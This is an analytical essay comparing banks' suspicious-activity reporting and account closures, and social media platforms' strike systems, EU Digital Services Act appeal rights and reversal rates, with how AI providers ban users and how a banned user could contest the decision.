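The law firm King & Spalding says in *FinCEN Relaxes Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements via Four New FAQs* that unnecessary and "defensive" SARs flood the authorities. Firms like this advise banks, so they have reason to sympathise with them. But some rules produce reports based on little suspicion. Many states have legalised cannabis, but it is still illegal under federal law, so banks file a SAR on a cannabis business even when it follows the state's rules. About 80% of these SARs flag nothing else suspicious, and about 13% record that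 the bank has dropped the client, according to The Marijuana Herald's *FinCEN Releases Latest Cannabis Banking Data, Raising Questions Over Reporting Rules* (2025).

Defenders of broad reporting can argue that a weak report may become useful later. A single odd transfer means little by itself, but it may matter if an investigator searches for the same name two years later and finds reports from three other banks. This is a reasonable case for a searchable archive, although the archive also holds the names of people like the café owner.

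American regulators have begun to reduce the pressure on banks. The October 2025 guidance confirms that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report. JD Supra's *FinCEN Clarifies Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* quotes Treasury Under Secretary Hurley, who objected that the hours banks spend recording such decisions are "not spent protecting Americans". Less paperwork makes it easier to clear an innocent customer, but it also leaves auditors with fewer records for judging whether the bank cleared the right people.

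In April 2026, FinCEN proposed that once a bank has set up a proper anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions only over the most serious failures in running it. In its summary, FinCEN (2026) says that banks should move resources from lower risks to higher ones. JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper* explains that, under the proposal, a programme can be effective without detecting everything. A government that wanted AI providers to report dangerous users could adopt this approach from the start and avoid decades of defensive reporting.

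### Accounts closed without reasons

An unexplained account closure is the closest thing in banking to a ban from an AI service. The bank may have acted because of an alert, the customer's country of origin or a calculation that the account costs more to check than it earns, and the customer often can't tell which. In 2023, the US Treasury found that money transmitters, charities working abroad and small foreign banks were especially likely to lose services, and that profit was a main reason. Dropping a whole group of customers saves a bank the cost of working out which of them are dangerous.

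Immigrants may be another such group. Berry (2026) reports in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown* that more than 20,000 American consumers had their accounts abruptly closed in the months before June 2026. The experts in the article believe banks were reacting to the Trump administration's immigration policies, which is plausible but does not establish why any one account was closed.

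The same administration has accused banks of dropping customers for their politics, which its officials call "debanking". In August 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to investigate. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, examined the nine largest and released preliminary findings in December (OCC, 2025). American Banker's *OCC says banks limited ties to controversial sectors* lists firearms makers, pornographers and private prisons among the businesses the banks had treated with caution.

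The final report, published in October 2026, draws on nearly 100,000 complaints and 420,000 pages of bank documents. A PNC employee objected to a media company because its conservative owners' public views were contrary to the bank's values, and PNC declined to give the company a line of credit. Capital One turned away a gun rights group and organisations that support abortion rights. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase refused commercial services to a conservative retailer, and that employees later removed references to the retailer's politics from internal records.

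*OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026) quotes the head of the OCC calling this "irrefutable evidence" of discrimination. The findings are good evidence that some decisions were political, but the OCC could not determine how common they were, and it was investigating an accusation its own government had already made. In one weak example, TD Bank worried about an anti-immigration group's views, but the group withdrew its loan application because it did not qualify.

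The OCC found that banks' rules "largely lacked clear and measurable standards" for judging risks to the banks' reputations, and warned that a bank could use money-laundering rules as a pretext to turn away a customer it disliked. An AI provider could use a category as broad as "cyber abuse" in the same way to ban a user, who would find the pretext as hard to prove as a bank customer would.

Two sets of American rules followed in April and June 2026. In them, the OCC, the NCUA and the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, barred themselves from pressing banks to drop customers over their political or religious views, or solely because a customer's lawful but politically disfavoured business might harm the bank's reputation. A bank can still close an account on its own initiative. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has promised action against discriminatory closures, though Law360's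 *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that this could test the limits of its authority.

The most important change for secrecy is the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*, which the Federal Reserve, FDIC, FinCEN, NCUA and OCC issued on 2 September 2026. Banks had asked how much they could tell a customer about suspected fraud without revealing a suspicious activity report (SAR). Under the statement, a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious transactions, and may say that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. It may do either even if a knowledgeable customer could guess that a SAR exists.

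This weakens the case for banning AI users without explanation. If a bank can show a customer which transactions raised concern despite its legal duty of secrecy, an AI provider, which has no such general duty, can usually tell a user which conversations did.

The joint statement permits explanations but does not require them. Pratt (2026), in *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, argues that regulators should make them mandatory. In Britain, for contracts made from 28 April 2026, banks generally have to give 90 days' notice of a closure and a specific explanation, and tell customers that they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which is independent and free. The government had promised reform after an internal file showed that Coutts, a private bank, had discussed the politician Nigel Farage's views before closing his account. The rules make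 exceptions for suspected serious crime and for explanations that the law forbids, so they help customers whom a bank finds unprofitable more than those it wrongly suspects of fraud.

Ninety days' notice would suit few AI bans for misuse, because a scammer could keep using the account during that time, but it would be reasonable when a provider wanted to stop serving a lawful kind of business. The ombudsman is easier to copy, since a user can complain after the ban has taken effect.

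### Where the comparison fails

A bank transfer records something the customer did, whereas a conversation may record a fear, a joke or a plan the user will never carry out. Some of the banks' rules would therefore make little sense for chatbots. For example, banks treat transactions with "no apparent lawful purpose" as suspicious, and a bank can ask why a café owner sent 80,000 dollars to a company that sells no coffee. An AI provider that applied the same rule to conversations would have to investigate users who were only curious.

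American constitutional law also gives little protection to bank records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers had no Fourth Amendment right in these records, because they were the bank's business records and the customers had shared the information voluntarily. That reasoning fits a private conversation with an AI about an illness less well. But a donation to a mosque or a bill from a clinic also shows an analyst something that the customer may not have told anyone, and Justice Powell warned in an earlier case that financial transactions can reveal a person's beliefs and associations. The two kinds of monitoring differ greatly, but bank monitoring also intrudes on privacy.

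Money can also be easier to trace than advice. A bank knows which account received a payment, can ask for an invoice, and can sometimes reverse the harm. In the 2025 fiscal year, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in stolen funds to a FinCEN tracing programme. Its partners froze about half, and $95.5 million went back to victims. An AI provider usually can't find out what a user did with an answer, and it can't take the answer back. Its reviewers therefore have to rely more on guesses about intent. This is a reason to require more evidence before a ban, even though the same difficulty makes that evidence harder to get. The comparison works better for AI agents, which may leave records on the websites and computers they use.

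Banks and AI providers also differ in who writes their rules. A bank must look for crimes that legislators have defined, and examiners can inspect its files. An AI provider mostly decides for itself what to prohibit, how much evidence it needs and whether to tell the police. It can be more lenient than a bank because no regulator will fine it for failing to report a borderline case, but nobody outside the company routinely checks its decisions for mistakes. Anyone who proposes giving AI providers bank-style powers, such as protection from lawsuits over mistaken reports, should explain who would inspect the providers' files.

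### Identity checks for AI users

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, 2023) borrowed directly from banking in proposing that companies renting out very large amounts of computing power should verify their customers and report high-risk ones to the government. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule for cloud companies with foreign customers. Both proposals concern the small number of high-spending customers who train powerful models. Checking every chatbot user would be a much larger intrusion.

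The argument for identity checks is that they would make bans last longer. An operator like the one behind the 24,000 fraudulent accounts on Anthropic's service would need thousands of real people or convincing forged documents, and a provider could more easily recognise a banned user who came back. Checks would also prevent some accounts from being wrongly linked, such as those of two flatmates who share a network address but have different passports.

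Criminals get around banks' identity checks by using money mules, people who knowingly or unknowingly let others move money through their accounts. The mule's identity document is real, but someone else controls the transactions. Paying people to open AI accounts would be at least as easy, so checking every AI user's identity would make evasion more expensive without ending it. Someone could also avoid the checks by running an open-weight model. Universal checks would attach a legal name to conversations about abortion, debt or a violent husband, and would exclude people who have no accepted document.

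These burdens are easier to justify for a small number of dangerous capabilities. Someone who wants a recipe shouldn't have to prove who they are, but a laboratory that wants detailed help with viruses can prove what it is and usually has staff to handle the paperwork.

### Shared blocklists

Providers could also tell one another whom they have banned, which would help against people who divide a project between several companies' models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities, but sharing a list of banned people would go much further.

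If AI providers automatically enforced each other's bans, one provider's mistake would lock a user out of all of them. Suppose someone uses six providers, each of which wrongly bans 1 user in 1,000, and the errors are independent. The chance of losing all six accounts by mistake is practically zero if each provider enforces only its own bans, but about 0.6% if each also enforces the others'. A person banned this way might be unable to find out which company made the original error.

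Banks have long shared warnings about customers, under rules that give those customers some protection. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act allows a bank to warn another but does not make the second bank close the account. Members of Cifas, a British fraud database, are not supposed to reject someone solely because of an entry there. Americans can see and dispute their records at ChexSystems, which tells banks about applicants' past account problems, because the law treats it much like a credit bureau. If AI companies shared a list of users, it would need at least these safeguards and an expiry date for each entry.

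Sharing technical clues would be less dangerous than sharing names. If one provider discovers a prompt that thousands of fraudulent accounts use, another can search for the same prompt and judge the results for itself. Providers need to be more careful with network addresses, because many strangers can use the same one.

Competition law is a further obstacle to sharing. Rival companies that agree to refuse the same customers may be organising an illegal boycott, and a shared list could tempt them to exclude a start-up that competes with them. Banks share information under a statute that protects them from liability if they follow its conditions. AI providers would probably want similar protection, and legislators could grant it for sharing specific clues about serious crimes but not for sharing bans based on rudeness, location or breaches of a commercial contract.

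## Comparison with content moderation on social media

Social media companies resemble AI providers more closely than banks do, because they mostly enforce rules they wrote themselves. In the first half of 2025, 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the EU enforced the platforms' own terms, according to the European Commission. EU law makes platforms explain these decisions and publish how often they reverse them, so platforms have released more evidence about their mistakes than AI providers have.

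### From removing posts to judging accounts

Early moderation resembled per-message screening. A moderator removed a post, but its author could post again right away. Platforms responded by keeping a record of each account's violations, usually called strikes. YouTube normally issues a warning for a first violation. The next violation results in a strike and a one-week ban on uploading. A second strike within 90 days results in a two-week ban, and after a third in the same period YouTube removes the channel. Each strike expires after 90 days.

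Meta's strikes last a year, according to *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) by the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to review its moderation decisions. For most violations, Meta gives no strike if the post is more than 90 days old. Facebook suspends repeat violators for longer and longer periods. Instagram doesn't suspend them. Short of a permanent ban, it only stops them from broadcasting live. This penalty is weak because accounts with fewer than about 1,000 followers can't broadcast live anyway.

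Expiry limits how many mistaken strikes heavy users accumulate. If a platform gave an innocent user one mistaken strike every two months and strikes expired after a year, the user would have about six at any time. If strikes never expired, the user would reach ten in 20 months.

Meta can bypass its strike system and ban an account over a single post that threatens serious violence or sexually exploits a child. The Board calls this approach "one and done".

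Platforms also look for groups of accounts that work together. Meta calls the deceptive kind "coordinated inauthentic behaviour", and bans the accounts for hiding who runs them, even if each post would be allowed on its own. Meta removed one such network in Romania in early 2025, before it built a real audience. Ordinary fake accounts are far more common. Meta removed 692 million from Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth.

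A ban usually also covers the person's other accounts and any they open later. YouTube softened this rule in October 2025, when it began letting some banned creators apply for a new channel after a year.

The Board's case involved most of these methods. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had collected many strikes in a year, and Meta had restricted the account ten times. He then posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta banned him for the threats, although he was just short of the strike limit, and disabled his linked accounts, two of which had also targeted her. The Board upheld the ban.

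### What an AI provider could copy

An AI provider could easily copy social media's expiry dates for violations, which would stop it from counting old classifier scores after it has deleted the text they were based on. It could also show users a list of their violations and when each one expires, so they could contest a mistake before it contributed to a ban.

The Board wants the number of strikes that leads to a ban to be published. That is a harder decision, because scammers could then stay just below the limit. A provider could publish the limit for minor violations, such as rudeness to a model, and keep the right to ban scammers immediately. It would also have to keep its explanations consistent. The Board found that Meta listed a 30-day restriction at five strikes on one page and at ten on another.

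### What changes without an audience

Readers can report a social media post that automated systems miss. Meta's systems missed both bullseye images, and Meta found them only because the journalist complained to employees she knew. If the man had described his plans to a chatbot instead, she would not have known there was anything to report. AI providers therefore depend more on their classifiers than social media companies do, and learn less about what those classifiers miss.

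People who read a public post can also help defend its author. If a platform bans someone over a joke, their followers can say that it was a joke, and an outside reviewer can judge the post without intruding on anyone's privacy. A user banned over a private conversation with an AI has no witnesses and has to let another stranger read it to get an independent opinion.

Social media platforms can leave a post up but stop recommending it, which limits the harm without silencing the author. AI providers lack this mild penalty because a chatbot's reply usually has one reader and no wider circulation to reduce. Removing a post also protects everyone who has not yet seen it, but a user whose conversation is deleted has already received the answer.

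Networks of fake accounts are also easier to recognise on social media. The accounts have to publicly like, share or comment on each other's posts to gain influence, and investigators can map those connections. Accounts that use the same AI model don't need to interact, so a provider has to link them by less direct clues, such as payment cards.

The distinction between public posts and private chats has exceptions. Social networks carry private messages, ChatGPT users can publish customised versions of the chatbot, called GPTs, and Grok answers users publicly on X. A provider could moderate published GPTs and public answers much as a platform moderates posts.

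### Users' rights under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a hosting service, which stores information at users' request, to send users in the EU a statement of reasons when it restricts their content or closes their account over it. The statement must give the facts the service relied on, the rule and why the content broke it, any use of automation, and how to contest the decision. The requirement doesn't apply to high-volume deceptive commercial content, such as spam.

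Users of an online platform, a hosting service that also distributes their information to the public, have two further rights. They can complain to the platform free of charge for at least six months after the decision. The platform may use software to help handle the complaint, but qualified staff must supervise, and the decision cannot be fully automated. Users can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, though its decision does not bind the platform. Small companies are generally exempt from providing either option.

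Platforms have not always let users exercise these rights effectively. In October 2025, the Commission preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process did not let users give explanations or supporting evidence, which made it hard for them to show why a decision was wrong. Meta denies breaking the law, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the yearly audits of large services and found that auditors gave the most negative opinions on moderation duties, especially the duty to handle complaints.

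The explanations can also be poor. Platforms must send a copy of each statement of reasons, without personal data, to a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, examined 630 million statements from eight platforms for the second half of 2025. X submitted almost none in the first 56 days, and its median delay was about 31 days. Earlier research summarised in the paper found that platforms often cited their terms of service without naming the provision. Such an explanation tells a banned user as little as an AI provider's notice of "cyber abuse" does.

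### How far these rights reach AI chat

The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, which puts it under the strictest level of the DSA. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives the threshold as 45 million monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT's search features had about 185.6 million in the six months to September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*.

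Search Engine Journal reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service", which counts as a search engine because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Before the designation, a Commission source said the conclusion would have been different for a chatbot built into a social network, such as Grok (Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

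It is unsettled whether the designation covers conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't run a search. Tech Policy Press compares ChatGPT to Snapchat, which the Commission designated for its social network but not its messages. However, OpenAI also has to assess risks from systems related to its search engine, and the chat function is arguably one of them.

Even a broad reading would not give banned users all the rights they have on Facebook. Users of online platforms have the right to file an internal complaint and to take a dispute to an outside body, but designation as a very large search engine does not make a service a platform. The designation does bring other duties, including risk assessments that cover fundamental rights. Approved researchers will also be able to request internal data to study wrongful bans if they can show that these are part of a systemic risk. Very large services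 must publish moderation figures every six months, starting within six months of designation, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. OpenAI's first report is therefore due by the end of February 2027.

OpenAI and Anthropic describe the law's scope differently, and neither company's choice of what to report settles what the law requires. OpenAI's report for 2025 covers all of ChatGPT, the catalogue of GPTs and the developer forum. OpenAI says users can challenge "certain moderation decisions" through internal complaints, but its cover letter doesn't specify which. Anthropic reported only on the parts of Claude.ai that it considers within the law. Its overview doesn't list them, though it mentions search results.

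Suppose a woman in Lyon publishes a GPT that gives legal advice, and OpenAI removes it from the catalogue. She has a strong claim to all three rights because strangers could find and use the GPT. If OpenAI instead bans her over private questions about poison for a novel, she could argue that it owes her a statement of reasons because ChatGPT hosts her stored conversations. Her claim to the other two rights is much weaker, because nobody else could see the conversations.

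A user would have the weakest case under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) if a provider banned her because her payment card matched one on a banned account. The DSA's rules on giving reasons and handling complaints cover bans imposed because information the user supplied broke the law or the service's terms. A provider could argue that the rules don't apply because a matching card is evidence about who she is, not forbidden content. Account-level monitoring often relies on this kind of evidence, so legislators who want to protect banned users should write rules that cover any ban, whatever evidence led to it.

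### What reversal rates reveal

Since July 2025, platforms have had to report complaints in a standard format. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, on Kieran Maynard's website, compiles the figures that very large services reported for the second half of that year.

| Service | Complaints decided | Fully or partly reversed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 15.4 million | 46.2% |
| Instagram | 8.7 million | 39.9% |
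| YouTube | 7.0 million | 9.6% |
| Facebook | 6.6 million | 30.1% |
| Snapchat | 131,000 | 11.8% |
| All services that disclosed outcomes | 45.3 million | 39.1% |

The total also includes online shops. These figures mostly concern posts and listings, so they aren't reversal rates for bans. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but disclosed no outcomes. Automattic, a smaller company that owns Tumblr, approved 42% of users' appeals, or 47% excluding duplicates.

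A high reversal rate on appeal may mean that the first decisions were careless or that the reviewers were generous. If e is the share of appealed decisions that were wrong, w the chance that a reviewer reverses a wrong decision, and g the chance that a reviewer reverses a right one, the reversal rate is ew + (1 − e)g. A platform that got 42% of its appealed decisions wrong would reverse about 40% of appealed decisions if its reviewers corrected 95% of the mistakes and never reversed a right decision. A platform that got only 10% wrong would have about the same reversal rate if its reviewers corrected 95% of the mistakes but also reversed 34% of the right decisions, perhaps to give people a second chance.

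Online shops may review appeals generously. The clothing retailer SHEIN, for example, reversed 93.5% of contested decisions. Many of its first decisions may have been wrong, but sellers may also have supplied a missing document or corrected a listing, which would justify a reversal even if the original removal was right.

A low reversal rate is equally ambiguous. YouTube may make fewer mistakes than TikTok, its reviewers may be more reluctant to admit them, or it may receive more unfounded complaints. The DSA lets a platform temporarily stop processing complaints from people who keep sending manifestly unfounded ones, and YouTube accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million such suspensions. Anthropic's reversal rate of 10.6% for appealed bans is close to YouTube's, but that doesn't mean the two companies make mistakes equally often.

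Meta has begun to publish a measure called enforcement precision, which doesn't depend on appeals (Meta, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*, 2026). For the third quarter of 2025, it estimated that more than 90% of its removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Instagram's reversal rate of 39.9% is compatible with that estimate, because people are more likely to appeal when a platform has treated them wrongly. But Meta produces these figures itself, and the estimate covers removed content, not bans.

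### When an outside body decides

Very few people take a dispute outside the platform. In the second half of 2025, there was about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. The platforms lost 85.5% of the outside disputes that reached a decision. Many lost because they did not send the evidence, so this figure is not proof that internal review is unfair.

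Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but no chatbots. If a platform doesn't send the disputed content within 30 days, the centre can decide in the user's favour by default. Between April 2025 and March 2026, 72% of its decisions were defaults. When it could review the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. Counting defaults as disagreements would raise that to 88%, so defaults probably explain much of the 85.5% as well. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that, in an earlier period, outside bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

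Users whose accounts are suspended are the least likely to get a real review. Appeals Centre Europe received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts but could examine the content in fewer than 150. It overturned about 35% of the suspensions it could examine, though so small a group may not be typical of all the disputes. It reports that Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Users who win by default may not get their accounts back.

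An AI provider would have to change this procedure before adopting it. The centre asks for the last post that broke the rules, but the reviewer of an AI ban may need months of history and the evidence linking the accounts. The centre also takes 65 days on average to review a dispute. A provider that deleted conversations after 30 days would need to preserve them once a user opened a dispute, or there might be nothing left to review.

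### Two false accusations

In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video consultation, and his phone copied them to Google's cloud. Google's software flagged the images as possible child abuse. The company closed his account and reported him, and the police obtained a warrant for his data. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the *New York Times* in 2022, identifying the father only as Mark.

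Mark appealed to Google and explained the infection. The police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred, but Google still refused to restore his account after he sent it the police report. He lost his emails, photographs and contacts, as well as his phone number, because Google was also his mobile provider. As a result, the police investigator had been unable to reach him by phone or email.

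Human review at Google did not prevent the mistake. The reviewers could judge what the photographs showed, but they needed the medical context to judge why Mark had taken them. Google also pointed to a video in his account that showed a young child lying in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark did not remember the video but thought it sounded like an innocent family moment. Looking at more of his history therefore led Google to a second misunderstanding.

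Reviewers might have better evidence in a similar case involving a chatbot. If a parent uploaded the same photograph to ChatGPT and asked whether the swelling needed a doctor, a reviewer could see the parent's stated reason for sharing it. The reviewer couldn't automatically accept that reason, because an abuser could invent a medical question as cover. But a reviewer who saw only the photograph would be in the same position as Google's reviewers.

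In 2025, many Instagram and Facebook users said that Meta had wrongly banned them for child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported on three men who lost their Instagram accounts this way, and Meta restored the accounts after the BBC contacted its press office. The company acknowledged a technical error affecting some Facebook groups but denied a wider problem with accounts.

Unlike Mark, the three men got their accounts back after press attention, but other users can't rely on that to reverse a ban. The Oversight Board later received more than 750 public comments on its case about account bans, many from people who said they had never posted anything related to the accusation. Some said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments, and others said intruders had used their accounts. The Board has not verified these claims, so they can't be used to estimate how many bans were wrong.

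Strikes and outside review may not help people accused of offences involving child abuse material. Meta can ban them after one alleged violation, and Appeals Centre Europe does not accept disputes about such material. Users facing the most serious accusation therefore have the fewest safeguards. There are good reasons to suspend their accounts immediately and to limit who sees the evidence, but they do not justify denying the user a careful second review.

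### Standards for a fair ban

The Santa Clara Principles, which civil-society groups and academics first published in 2018 and revised in 2021, ask platforms to publish figures on their moderation, notify affected users and offer an appeal. The notice should identify the content at issue and the rule applied. On appeal, someone who was not involved in the first decision should consider any new information from the user and explain the result. The principles are voluntary, but researchers have used them to assess platforms' reports.

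The Oversight Board set out similar principles for account bans in June 2026. It wants companies to tell users whether automation or a government request contributed to the ban, let them read the reasons after they lose access, and let them respond in writing. The Board also objects to appeals that send the same evidence through the same automated process, since the result is unlikely to change.

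These standards would have helped Mark only if the reviewer had been willing to act on new evidence. Mark had explained the photographs and could show that the police had cleared him, but Google did not change its decision. Providers therefore need a rule about what evidence can overturn an accusation. If the police find that no crime occurred, the provider should at least have to explain why it is keeping the ban.

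The Board cannot yet offer most banned users a remedy either, because its rules don't allow them to bring such cases themselves. It could examine the Instagram ban because Meta referred it. For now, its proposals on statistics may be more useful to AI providers. It asks companies to report immediate bans separately from those that follow repeated violations, and to give the rule behind each immediate ban. If Anthropic broke down its 11.4 million bans and the resulting appeals this way, outsiders could see whether people accused of serious offences win their appeals more often than people banned for their location.
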